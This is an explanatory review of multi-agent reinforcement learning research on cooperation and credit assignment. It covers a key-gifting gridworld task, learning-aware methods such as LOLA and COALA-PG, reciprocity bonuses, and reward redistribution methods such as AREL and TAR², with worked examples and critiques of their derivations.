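Malenfant and Richards trained each method ten times from different random starting points. Each run used 32 parallel copies of the environment, with 10,000 episodes per copy, or 320,000 in total. All the policies included a recurrent network.

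Random agents opened both doors in only a few per cent of episodes, and agents trained with every method ended up succeeding less often. The collective reward wasn't too rare for the trained agents to encounter, because their behaviour was largely random at the start of training. At a success rate of 2%, the first 1,000 episodes in each of the 32 copies would contain about 640 successes in total.

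The number of key drops explains much of the decline. An ideal pair drops the key once per episode, after the first door opens. By the end of training, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN agents never dropped the key, and MAPPO and SAF agents almost never did. The value factorization agents sometimes dropped it at first, but later learned to hold it or avoid it. IPPO's agents alternated in which one dropped the key more often. Agents trained with COMA and the ordinary policy gradient kept dropping the key at a low rate, but COMA's agents still almost never opened both doors, and their training became unstable.

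Agents trained with MAPPO, IPPO and SAF learned half of the task: they opened their own doors, and so earned more reward than random agents. They failed at the gift itself, because an agent that had used the key then kept it. Agents trained with COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN also lost their individual rewards, so they often failed before they had anything to give.

A control experiment helps explain this difference. Malenfant and Richards gave a single agent one key and one door, with a reward of 1 for opening it. PPO and the ordinary policy gradient learned this task. Deep Q-learning, which the value factorization methods build on, never succeeded more than 50% of the time, even after an extensive search for better settings. The second agent therefore can't be the only reason for the poor results of VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. MAPPO's failure is stronger evidence that agents have trouble giving up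 the key, because related methods solved the single-agent task and MAPPO's own agents opened their doors.

Malenfant and Richards suspect that updates to a shared value make learning harder. When nobody drops the key, one agent earns nothing, and its experience adds noise to the estimates its partner also learns from. Agents that drop the key too early earn no reward for it, which can make dropping it look useless in general.

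Malenfant and Richards tested whether agents failed mainly because they couldn't tell a premature drop from a useful one. They told each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key. COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and the ordinary policy gradient all still performed below random, and COMA and QMIX again failed to earn even their individual rewards. Knowing when a drop is safe was evidently not enough for agents to learn that dropping the key brings reward.

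More exploration didn't solve the problem either. When VDN and QMIX kept choosing random actions for longer, their success rose roughly to the level of random play. Changes that made the PPO methods more random also raised collective success slightly, but lowered total reward. These agents succeeded a little more often because they dropped the key by chance, without having learned that dropping it was useful.

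### Changing the rewards

Malenfant and Richards changed the reward in several ways to find out which part of it made learning difficult. They used policy gradient agents that also received their own last action as input, because these agents could learn to open both doors some of the time.

In one version, an agent received a reward the first time it dropped the key after opening its own door. Collective success then rose faster than with the normal rewards, as one would expect if the delay between the drop and its reward had been slowing learning. But even with this extra reward, the agents were far from reliable. Both still had to find the key and the right door, and the second agent still had to use the key the first had dropped.

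A penalty for holding the key after use was meant to encourage giving, but the agents seemed to avoid the key altogether. The paper gives the penalty as 0.5 per step in one place and 1 in another, but even the smaller figure is enough to explain this result. An untrained agent that chooses among six actions with equal probability takes about five other steps before it happens to drop the key, so it loses 2.5 points, five times its reward for opening its door. Until it learns to drop the key promptly, it does better by not picking it up.

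Malenfant and Richards also tried each reward on its own. With only the individual reward, collective success disappeared, because R is then 0 and the first agent to reach the key has no reason to pass it on. With only the collective reward, the giver has a reason, but success was still much lower than with both rewards. The individual reward probably helps because it teaches each agent to use a key before any gift has led to a reward. If an agent gets no reward for opening its own door, the pair has to complete the whole sequence by chance before either agent learns anything from a reward. In another test, they added small random rewards around the normal ones and shrank the random rewards during training, which also severely reduced success.

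### Four agents and four kinds of berry

A second task based on the same practice led to hoarding. In *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025) placed four agents on a 30×30 grid. Each quarter of the grid has its own kind of berry, and trees in the middle mark a place where agents can leave berries for others. At the end of the episode, each agent receives its own reward, which grows exponentially with the number of kinds it has collected. For example, if the reward doubled with each kind, an agent with one kind would earn 2 points and an agent with all four would earn 16. Each step also carries a small penalty.

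Over 7,000 training episodes from each of ten random starting points, the agents mostly learned to collect berries in their own quarter. The time they spent holding berries rose quickly and levelled off after about 3,000 episodes, and the number they dropped fell almost to zero.

This result is harder to interpret than the failure with the key. A second berry of the same kind earns nothing, so giving it away takes only the steps needed to carry it to the trees. But the giver benefits only if another agent leaves a kind that it lacks. When nobody else is giving, an agent that makes a trip just to leave a berry gets nothing back for those steps, so hoarding is the correct response. An agent could also improve its score without any gifts by walking to the other quarters, and the agents hardly learned to do that either. Their behaviour may therefore reflect a missing incentive, poor exploration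 or a failure of credit assignment. Nguyen and colleagues tested only PPO methods, on a task that they describe as still under development.

### A small grid and unequal settings

The Manitokan grid has only 16 cells, so the agents don't have far to search, which makes their failures more striking. The small grid also means that the agents often compete for the same key at close range, and success depended on which moved first. When Malenfant and Richards alternated the order between episodes, policy gradient agents with the extra input did much worse, and with a random order they almost never succeeded. The gift is also less hidden than its name suggests, because a recipient in a neighbouring cell can see a key that appears on the floor. Malenfant and Richards note that richer observations could make credit assignment easier but might also introduce new complications.

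The task is easier with two agents. In a larger group with one key, the first giver receives the collective reward only if every later agent uses the key and all but the last pass it on. If each of three later agents does its part nine times in ten, the group succeeds in 73% of episodes. If each does so one time in twenty, the group succeeds in about one episode in 8,000. The expected delay also grows with the number of agents.

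The finding that the methods failed is more secure than the comparison between them. Malenfant and Richards used very different *learning rates*, which set the size of each update. Their published settings list 0.00005 for COMA and the ordinary policy gradient, 0.00001 for MAPPO and IPPO, and 0.0003 for SAF. For VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, the rate started at 0.01 and fell to 0.000001. Different methods often need different rates, and they did search for good settings, but a difference in results could still come from the rate rather than from how a method assigns credit. They also describe IPPO inconsistently, since the main text says it had no learned value estimate but the settings list one.

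The central methods may also have had too little information to perform well. Their usual advantage is access to the full state of the environment during training. Here the state included only what the agents could see, so a key outside both views was missing from it. The settings list 54 inputs for QMIX's mixing network, which matches two agents' views, but only 27 for COMA's critic, which matches one. If that list is complete, COMA's critic didn't receive the partner's view or action, and the experiment was a weak test of counterfactual credit. A critic with access to the whole grid might do better.

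The basic test also left out each agent's own last action, which Rashid and colleagues gave QMIX agents along with their current observation. When Malenfant and Richards added this input, QMIX, COMA and MAPPO still failed, but the ordinary policy gradient agents began to leave the key for each other.

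## How agents learned to leave the key: action history and the partner's learning

Ordinary policy gradient agents opened both doors much more often than random agents once Malenfant and Richards added each agent's last action to what it sees. They encoded the action as a list of six numbers, one for each possible action, with a 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the rest.

### What the last action adds

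A policy network outputs probabilities, and the program uses them to draw an action at random. The network doesn't receive the chosen action unless the program feeds it back in. Without that input, an agent has to infer what it did from changes in the nine cells it can see. Malenfant and Richards reasoned that such an agent has no record of giving the key away, so it can't connect the gift with the reward that follows.

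This explanation is incomplete. A policy gradient doesn't need the agent to remember the drop, because the training program records every action and reinforces the recorded drop when the reward arrives. In the earlier test, agents whose observations showed whether they held the key could also have worked out that they had dropped it, because opening a door doesn't use the key up, but they still did worse than random agents.

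Including the last action in the input may also help the giver leave the key on the floor instead of picking it up again. The critic may benefit too, because in these agents it had no memory and estimated the value of each situation from the current input alone. With the last action in that input, it can distinguish a view of the grid just after a drop from the same view at another time.

Malenfant and Richards also tried longer histories. Agents given their last eight or sixteen actions did about as well as those given one, and the results varied less with sixteen. Agents given two or four did worse, and the researchers don't explain why. A single action is probably enough because the policy's recurrent network can store the sequence as it arrives.

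When the program shuffled the eight actions at random, success fell almost to zero. The shuffled list would have been enough if an agent needed to know only that it had recently dropped the key, but it doesn't show whether the agent did so before opening its door, which would be a mistake, or after, which would be a gift. Shuffling also hides which action was the latest and turns the same history into many different inputs. The test therefore shows that order matters, but not that the agents use the memory of giving.

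It remains unclear why MAPPO, QMIX and COMA couldn't use the new input. Malenfant and Richards suspect that, at least for MAPPO, the cause is PPO's limit on how much one batch can change the policy. But MAPPO also trained at a fifth of the policy gradient agents' learning rate, which could also be a cause.

### Anticipating what the partner will learn

The policy gradient agents that succeeded were still unreliable, and their success rate varied widely. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the partner's learning, which keeps changing the value of dropping the key.

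A *learning-aware* method includes the partner's learning in the agent's own update. The original one is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced for agents that each pursue their own reward. Let V₁ and V₂ be the expected returns of two agents, and θ₁ and θ₂ the parameters of their policies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were going to stay the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

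V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the step that the partner is about to take if it is an ordinary learner, η is the size of that step, and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the partner's parameters. For small steps, this leads to the update direction

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy alters what agent 2 learns next, and ∇₂V₁ measures how the resulting change in agent 2's policy affects agent 1's return.

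A small gift game shows what the second term can do. The giver hands over the key with probability x, which lowers its own reward by 0.1. The recipient then uses the key with probability y, which gives both agents a reward of 1. Their expected returns are V₁ = x(y − 0.1) and V₂ = xy. Suppose x = 0.2 and the untrained recipient has y = 0.05. If x and y are the parameters, the ordinary gradient of V₁ with respect to x is 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the giver learns to stop giving.

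The recipient practices only when it receives a key, so its next learning step is ηx. Giving more often therefore speeds up its learning, and the second LOLA term adds 0.2η to the giver's gradient. If η is above 0.25, the total is positive and the giver keeps giving while the recipient improves. But if the giver hands over the key only once in a hundred episodes, the term shrinks to 0.01η and η has to exceed 5 for the total to be positive, so LOLA is better at sustaining giving than at starting it.

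Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other agent's last move. They also tested LOLA in a grid game. When an agent takes a coin of its partner's colour, it gains 1 point and its partner loses 2. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour, but about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

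Each agent computed these updates using the other's network parameters. When agents had to estimate the parameters from observed behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%. LOLA also treats the partner as an ordinary learner, which is wrong if the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) links this inconsistency to "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt.

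The original update also leaves out part of the benefit. In the gift game, giving is worth more after the recipient has taken its step, and counting this would add another 0.2η to the giver's gradient. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) uses the omitted part to build a more stable method, which *LOQA* (2024) describes as a blend of LOLA and a variant with strong convergence guarantees.

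### A correction for the collective reward

Malenfant and Richards derive a different learning-aware term, meant for tasks that pay both individual and collective rewards. They begin by splitting agent i's objective into two parts:

J = J_ind + J_col, with J_col = E[γᵀr_c].

J_ind covers the reward for the agent's own door, r_c is the collective reward, and E is the average over episodes. The collective reward can come only at the final step T, when the last door opens.

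Once agent i has opened its own door, the collective reward depends on its partner, agent j. Malenfant and Richards assume that agent j also learns by policy gradient, so its updates follow the gradient of the logarithm of its policy. They therefore weight the collective reward by the log-probability of agent j's final action:

Ĵ_col = E[log πⱼ · r_c].

They then differentiate this estimate and move the gradient from the policy to the reward:

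∇Ĵ_col = E[∇log πⱼ · r_c] = E[log πⱼ · ∇r_c].

If the two factors on the right are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, E[log πⱼ] · E[∇r_c]. Dividing by the expected log-probability gives

E[∇r_c] = ∇Ĵ_col / E[log πⱼ].

Malenfant and Richards insert this expression into the policy gradient wherever the gradient of the collective reward appears. Each agent's update is then the ordinary policy gradient plus a correction term. The correction is a second derivative of the collective objective with respect to both agents' parameters, divided by an expected log-probability.

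The correction still requires information about the partner's policy. Since both agents receive the same collective reward and have the same best policy, Malenfant and Richards also propose a *self-correction*, in which agent i uses only its own policy and parameters:

∇ᵢĴ_col / E[log πᵢ].

### Where the derivation breaks down

The step that moves the gradient from the policy to the reward is invalid, because the policies affect how often the reward arrives but not its size. Suppose the partner opens the last door with probability q, and the reward for this is 1. The expected reward is then q, and its derivative with respect to q is 1. The expression with the gradient on the policy gives this correct value, q × (1/q) × 1 = 1. The expression with the gradient on the reward gives 0, because the reward for opening the door is 1 whatever q is.

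For the same reason, the ordinary policy gradient isn't missing a term. As long as the partner's policy stays the same, the gradient points in the right direction on average, because the returns reflect how often a dropped key leads to two open doors. Accounting for the partner's next update requires a model of that update, such as LOLA's Δθ₂. The self-correction has no such model, although learning-aware methods inspired it.

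The step that treats log-probability and reward as independent also fails, because the partner's final action determines whether the collective reward arrives. Suppose the partner opens the door with probability 0.9 and otherwise does something that earns nothing. The average of log-probability times reward is then 0.9 × log 0.9, or about −0.09. The product of the two averages is −0.33 × 0.9, or about −0.29, which is three times as large.

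The proof also assumes that the episode succeeded, which is rarely true early in training. The published algorithm seems to avoid this restriction by comparing the collective reward with the critic's estimate of it, so a failed episode counts against the actions that led to it.

The divisor has the wrong sign. Malenfant and Richards call the expected log-probability the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness, but entropy is the negative of that number. Log-probabilities are never positive, so dividing by their average reverses the gradient. As written, the self-correction would discourage the behaviour that leads to two open doors. The experiments suggest the opposite, and the paper's chart of the self-correction shows positive values, so the code may use the entropy with its usual sign.

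The algorithm divides by the log-probability of the agent's last action, which also changes the size of the gradient. Ignoring the sign, this multiplies the gradient by 0.56 if the agent chooses among six actions at random, by 9.5 if the action had probability 0.9, and by 99.5 if it had probability 0.99. The pseudocode could mean that the algorithm scales only the gradient of that last action or the gradient of the whole episode. In the first case, the term stays within bounds, because the gradient of a nearly certain action shrinks at about the same rate. But the giver's last action is whatever it does while its partner opens the second door, so the term would have little to do with dropping the key. In the second case, the term includes the drop but can become extremely large.

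Finally, the agent has to distinguish collective rewards from individual ones. Malenfant and Richards treat any reward of at least 1 as collective and anything smaller as individual. This works for the agent that opens its door first, but the other agent receives both rewards at once, so the rule counts the full 1.5 as collective. If the two kinds of reward were similar in size, the agent would need a separate label for each.

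In practice, the self-correction seems to add the policy gradient for the collective reward a second time, weighted by how certain the agent is of its last action. Such a term could still be useful, but the proof doesn't establish this, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

### Success and variance over 26,000 episodes

Malenfant and Richards compared six versions of the policy gradient agent, all with the last action as input. They trained the agents for seven days, or 26,000 episodes in each parallel copy of the environment. The *maximum entropy* version receives a bonus for keeping its policy random. One version of LOLA looks ahead through the partner's next step, and the other adds the LOLA term to the ordinary gradient.

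| Version | Uses the partner's policy | Collective success | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | No | Fairly high | High, with steep spikes |
| Maximum entropy | No | Fairly high | Like the ordinary version, except very early |
| Correction | Yes | Fairly high | Somewhat lower and steadier |
| Self-correction | No | Fairly high | Lowest |
| LOLA, look-ahead | Yes | Similar to self-correction by the end, but below the ordinary version overall | Higher than self-correction |
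| LOLA, added term | Yes | Similar to self-correction by the end, but below the ordinary version overall | Well below the ordinary version, but still unstable |

All six versions, including the ordinary one, learned to leave the key, so the last action accounts for most of the progress and the self-correction mainly makes success more reliable. Malenfant and Richards suggest that the version with the partner's policy did worse because a second policy adds noise to the update. The corrected agents were also slower to learn to earn their first reward quickly.

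LOLA was sensitive to its learning rate. The agents didn't learn to cooperate at a rate of 1, and at 0.0005 they did, but with large swings. When only one agent used the self-correction, variance still fell, but learning was slower and success lower than when both used it.

In another experiment, Malenfant and Richards subtracted the self-correction term instead of adding it. Over 11,000 episodes, the agents learned to open their own doors but competed for the key and avoided dropping it, and collective success declined. The term therefore affects whether agents cooperate, as well as how much their results vary. Malenfant and Richards also tried dividing by the probability itself instead of its logarithm, though they had no theoretical reason to do so. Subtracting this version of the term suppressed cooperation more abruptly, and one agent often got most of the reward.

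These results would also make sense if the self-correction simply gave the collective reward more weight. Adding the term would then encourage agents to drop the key, and subtracting it would encourage them to keep the key. Malenfant and Richards report a correlation of 0.996 between the size of the term and the success rate, but the term is computed from the collective reward, so the two would rise together anyway. A useful control would be an ordinary policy gradient agent with the collective reward doubled. Malenfant and Richards tested each reward on its own, but not this combination.

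### Reciprocity when agents can observe each other

The self-correction requires no information about the partner. Other recent methods get agents to return favours by giving them more information about each other. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on social dilemmas, where agents may also lack an incentive to help.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, give an agent a bonus for returning favours and harms. Their agents, called *Reciprocators*, measure influence much as COMA does, by comparing another agent's expected return after an action with its expected return if that action is averaged out. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or hurt it, minus how much it has helped or hurt the partner. At each step it receives

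bonus = balance so far × its influence on the partner.

Suppose the partner's help has raised the Reciprocator's expected return by 0.9. If the Reciprocator then raises the partner's return by 0.5, it receives a bonus of 0.45, and the balance falls from 0.9 to 0.4. If the balance is negative, the Reciprocator receives a bonus for harming the partner. The Reciprocator thus rewards its partner for helping, using only actions already available in the game.

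In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a Reciprocator paired with an ordinary learner averaged −1.03 per round and its partner −1.06, close to full cooperation. In the coin game, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's parameters. The bonus soon shrank to a negligible share of the total reward in the coin game, which lessens the concern that it turns the game into a different, fully cooperative one. Zhou and colleagues had to set the weight of the bonus by hand. When paired with an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator also kept moving between more and less cooperation, because the bonus faded once the partner became predictable.

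Reciprocators don't need information about how their partners learn, but they do need to observe the full state of the game and every agent's actions and rewards. In the Manitokan task, a recipient that didn't observe its partner dropping the key couldn't count that action in the balance.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, let an agent observe its partner's learning directly. Their agent remembers a long series of episodes, between which the partner updates its policy. The partner's learning is then part of the agent's environment, so an ordinary policy gradient over the whole series can take it into account. The agent doesn't need to know the partner's parameters or learning rule.

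The difficulty is that a partner usually learns from a batch of B parallel episodes, so one action in one episode has only a small effect on its update, but the update affects all B copies. The method, COALA-PG, therefore gives each action the credit

(reward in the rest of this episode) / B + average reward in later episodes across all copies.

Suppose B is 10, and a helpful action loses the agent 1 point now but changes the partner's update enough to add 0.2 points in the later episodes of every copy. The credit is −1/10 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the agent learns to help. A method that used only the agent's own copy would give the action a credit of −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 and discourage it.

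In the prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other only if their training partners included ordinary learners. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Meulemans and colleagues explain that such agents don't visibly learn during the series of episodes, so no agent can discover that cooperating changes what a partner does later. The COALA-PG agents also got the ordinary learners to cooperate on terms that were unfair to those learners. In a two-player game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less than agents trained with earlier methods did.

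The same analysis helps to explain why LOLA's results depend on how far ahead its agents look. When a LOLA agent looks only a few steps ahead, the partner it predicts is still similar to the real one, and the two learn to cooperate. If it looks many steps ahead, it predicts a partner that is easier to influence than the real one and tries to exploit it. When both agents do this, both end up with low rewards.

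COALA-PG's long memory could help when a gift is hidden. Over many episodes, a giver might detect that the keys it drops lead to open doors more and more often, even if it never sees the recipient pick one up. But Meulemans and colleagues didn't test this kind of task, and the agent would first have to drop the key often enough to detect the trend.

Reciprocity can also work through third parties. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a donor gives up some of its own reward to benefit a recipient, and the recipient then publishes a rating of the donor. Later donors see the ratings and decide how much to give. A generous act can therefore benefit the donor later, but only through a chain of other agents' decisions, which ordinary policy gradients treat as noise.

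The reciprocity gradient calculates how a gift changes the donor's rating and how that rating changes what the donor later receives. Suppose that giving one more unit lowers the donor's score by 1 point and raises its rating by 0.5. Three later donors each give it 0.4 more units for every point of rating, and each unit received adds 3 points to its score. The original donor then receives 3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6 more units, worth 1.8 points, for a net gain of 0.8 points. The method does this calculation by differentiating through models of the other agents, which it fits to their public behaviour.

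Lin and colleagues report that the method earned 99% of what full cooperation would bring, as much as it earned with direct access to the other agents' policies. Four comparison methods ended up giving everyone the same amount whenever the task required telling recipients apart. The other agents followed fixed social rules and didn't learn, so the experiments didn't test the method with recipients whose skill was changing. The method also relies on a public rating after every gift, and a recipient can't rate a giver it doesn't know about.

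## Dividing an end-of-episode team reward over time steps and agents

If every agent receives the team's reward, agents benefit from helping even without ratings or returned favours, but they still have to learn which of their actions helped. Researchers study this problem mostly in simulated battles and football, where they add up the points a team earns and give every agent the total at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, so a battle with 5 agents and 60 time steps provides only one number for evaluating 300 actions.

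For a single agent, RUDDER splits a late reward into parts and assigns them to earlier time steps. Its successors for teams must also assign each part to an agent.

### From one reward per step to one per agent

*Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) introduced AREL, which divides the team reward over time steps. Its model uses *attention*, a mechanism that weights pieces of information by their computed relevance to the one being processed. One layer compares what an agent observes at each step with what it observed earlier, and another compares the agents with each other at the same step. A final network adds up the results for all agents and predicts one reward per time step.

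The model learns from complete episodes. Training reduces the following loss, where T is the number of steps:

(sum of predicted rewards − team reward)² / T + ω × variance of the predicted rewards

Many ways of dividing the team reward add up to the right total. The variance term favours the more even ones, because agents learn slowly from a few isolated rewards. In a task where agents push a large ball together, they earned much less when the term's weight, ω, was zero or very large.

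Xiao and colleagues tested AREL with teams of 15 agents that had to push a ball, chase prey or spread out over landmarks. AREL earned the highest average reward in all three tasks, while a version of RUDDER that read all the agents' observations as one long input failed. AREL also had the highest win rate in two of three battles in the video game StarCraft, and roughly tied with another attention method in the third. In one battle, agents trained on the redistributed reward alone had a win rate about 10% lower than agents that also received part of the original reward at the end of the episode.

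At each step, AREL gives every agent the same reward. If it rewards the step when a giver drops a key, the recipient gets the same reward for whatever it is doing then. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer, 2022) therefore uses a model that predicts a separate return for each agent. As in RUDDER, an agent's reward is the change in its predicted return from one step to the next.

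She and her colleagues compared shared and separate rewards on a line of 13 positions with two agents and one coin. The team earns 0.25 when one agent reaches the coin and 1 when both reach it together. The coin then moves to a random position, and the agents receive the total after 200 steps. Moving together earns more reward if the pair collects more than a quarter as many coins as it would by splitting up. Midway through training, agents with a shared redistributed reward were each collecting coins in their own half of the line, while agents with separate rewards tended to move together across all of it. Both pairs eventually reached similar solutions, but the pair with separate rewards got there much faster.

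The loss in Agent-Time Attention balances errors in the predicted team return against errors in the predicted individual returns. The paper suggests adjusting this balance because shared rewards tend to make agents lazy and individual rewards selfish. It doesn't explain how to obtain the individual returns when the environment gives only a team reward.

STAS (2023) first divides the return over time and then gives each agent a part based on an estimate of its *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory.

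### The Shapley value of a gift

An agent's Shapley value is what it adds to the team's reward when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the team could assemble. In a simple example of a gift, the team earns 1 if the giver hands over a key and the recipient opens a door with it, and neither agent can earn anything alone. Whichever agent joins first adds 0, and the second adds 1. Each agent joins first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, and the two values add up to the team's reward.

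The Shapley values change if the recipient can sometimes manage without the gift. For example, if it finds a spare key in 60% of episodes, it earns 0.6 on average by itself. The giver still adds nothing when it joins first, and now adds only 0.4 when it joins second, so its Shapley value falls to 0.2 and the recipient's rises to 0.8.

An exact calculation needs the reward of every possible group of agents. Two agents form 4 groups, counting the empty one, but 20 agents form more than a million. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues note in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, so practical methods estimate the values from a random sample of groups. The environment gives a reward only for the full team, so the network also has to estimate what smaller groups would have earned.

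Splitting the reward also changes the giver's incentive. In the example from the first section, the giver gave up 0.1 and received a reward of 1 after 50 steps if the recipient used the gift, so giving was worthwhile if the recipient used it more than 16.5% of the time. If a redistribution method gives the giver only half the reward, but at the moment of the gift, the threshold rises to 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. For a delay of 150 steps, the same change lowers the threshold from 45% to 20%, so the giver is better off with half the reward and no delay. But if the giver gives up 0.6 and the recipient always uses the gift, the giver receives 0.5 and loses 0.1 overall, although the team gains 0.4. A fair split can therefore remove the incentive that the team reward was meant to provide.

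### How TAR² sets its weights

The most developed of these methods is TAR² (temporal-agent reward redistribution), which first appeared in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation* (2024). Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues described a fuller version in *TAR²* (2025) and rewrote that paper in October 2025 as *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

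TAR² multiplies the team reward by two weights:

reward of agent i at step t = agent weight × time weight × team reward

The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at every step. Suppose the team reward is 10, a step has a time weight of 0.4, and the giver has an agent weight of 0.75 at that step. For that step, the giver receives 3 and the recipient receives 1.

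The model that sets the weights takes as input each agent's observation and action at every step. In each of its three blocks, one attention layer attends to earlier steps, and another estimates each agent's marginal contribution from random groups of agents, as in STAS. The model also receives the final observations and actions, so it can credit the same early action differently in a win and a loss. Kapoor and colleagues added this input because earlier methods credited an action with its average result, even in episodes that ended quite differently.

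In the version from February 2025, the model is trained to reduce

(team reward − sum of predicted rewards)² − λ × sum of log p,

averaged over stored episodes. Here p is the probability that an additional network assigns to the action an agent really took, judging by the model's internal representation of the episode. Reducing this part of the loss makes the representation keep track of what each agent did. The constant λ sets its importance.

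The rewritten TAR² paper changes how the method makes its shares add up to the team reward. The network now learns contribution scores of any size, and a separate fixed calculation converts them into shares with the correct total. The February version already normalized its predictions before assigning rewards to agents, but it also trained the network to match the total. Methods such as AREL, by contrast, preserve the team reward only as far as their predictions are accurate. Kapoor and colleagues now state that TAR² leaves the best policy unchanged however inaccurate its model is.

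### Crediting the drop and not the steps around it

A short, simplified episode of the key task starts when the giver has opened its own door and still holds the key. The team receives a single reward of 1 when the second door opens. An even split over five steps and two agents gives each agent 0.1 per step. The last column shows what the giver should receive if its Shapley value of 0.5 is for the drop alone.

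| Step | Giver | Recipient | Giver's reward, even split | Giver's reward, credit for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns | Turns | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Drops the key | Turns | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Walks away | Picks up the key | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | Turns | Turns to its door | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | Turns | Opens its door | 0.1 | 0 |

TAR² can represent the last column with a time weight of 0.5 on step 2 and an agent weight of 1 for the giver at that step. Steps 3 to 5 share the remaining time weight of 0.5, and the recipient has an agent weight of 1 at each of them.

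The giver receives 0.5 in total either way, but a policy gradient multiplies each action by the sum of rewards from that step onward. With the even split, this return is 0.5 for the turn in step 1, 0.4 for the drop in step 2 and 0.3 for walking away in step 3, so the drop doesn't stand out. With the credit concentrated on the drop, the return is 0.5 for both the turn and the drop and 0 afterwards, so walking away no longer gets any credit. The turn still gets credit, which only a good critic can remove, by learning that the giver was likely to drop the key whether or not it turned first.

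To learn this division, the model needs episodes in which the giver drops the key and stays, and episodes in which it walks away with the key. If the giver always walks away after dropping the key, the data can't separate the effects of the two actions. Any division of the 0.5 between them fits the total equally well, and AREL's variance term would favour an even split. Trained agents rarely produce the episodes needed, since under most of the methods tested on the Manitokan task, they stopped dropping the key.

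Showing the model the final outcome creates another problem, because in this task the last action reveals whether the second door opened. The February model could therefore predict the total perfectly by checking the last step and dividing the reward of 1 evenly, without finding the drop. Neither part of its loss would correct this, because the predicted total would already be correct, and predicting the agents' actions doesn't require identifying which ones mattered.

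Unlike RUDDER, TAR² uses only positive weights, so it can't take reward away from a harmful action in a successful episode. When the team earns nothing, every agent receives nothing at every step, so a giver that drops the key at the right moment gets no credit if the recipient ignores the key. With an untrained recipient, the giver's average credit is therefore small and, as with RUDDER, may not make up for what the giver loses by dropping the key.

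### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

The guarantee for TAR² relies on *potential-based reward shaping*, a way of adding rewards during an episode without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state of the environment. When the state changes from s to s′, the agent receives an additional reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the additional rewards over an episode with three transitions are

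[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The discounted sum is therefore γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state), where T is the number of transitions. The agent can't influence the first state, and the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Every policy then gains or loses the same amount on average, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

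For the key task, the potential could be 0.5 whenever the first door is open and the key is on the floor, and 0 otherwise. The giver earns 0.5 for dropping the key and loses 0.5 if it picks it up again, so it can't accumulate reward by dropping the key repeatedly, as it could if drops earned 0.5 and pickups lost nothing. When the recipient picks up the key, the potential returns to 0 and the giver loses its 0.5, but by then the useful drop has happened and the team reward is closer.

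Kapoor and colleagues use an extension of this result to several agents, each with its own potential. Shaping then preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. It also preserves bad equilibria. For example, if the giver never drops the key and the recipient never tries to use one, neither can improve the outcome alone.

The proof in the February version of the TAR² paper defines an agent's potential at step t as the total reward TAR² has assigned to it so far. Each change in potential is the agent's next reward, so the intermediate terms cancel when the changes are summed. But any sequence of rewards can be written as changes in its own running total, including rewards that alter the best policy. The cancellation therefore doesn't prove that TAR²'s rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

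The theorem requires a potential that depends on the state. The running total in TAR² also depends on how the episode will end, so the same state has different potentials in episodes that later succeed and episodes that later fail. The potential at the end isn't constant either, because it equals the agent's whole share of the team reward, which the agent can change by acting differently.

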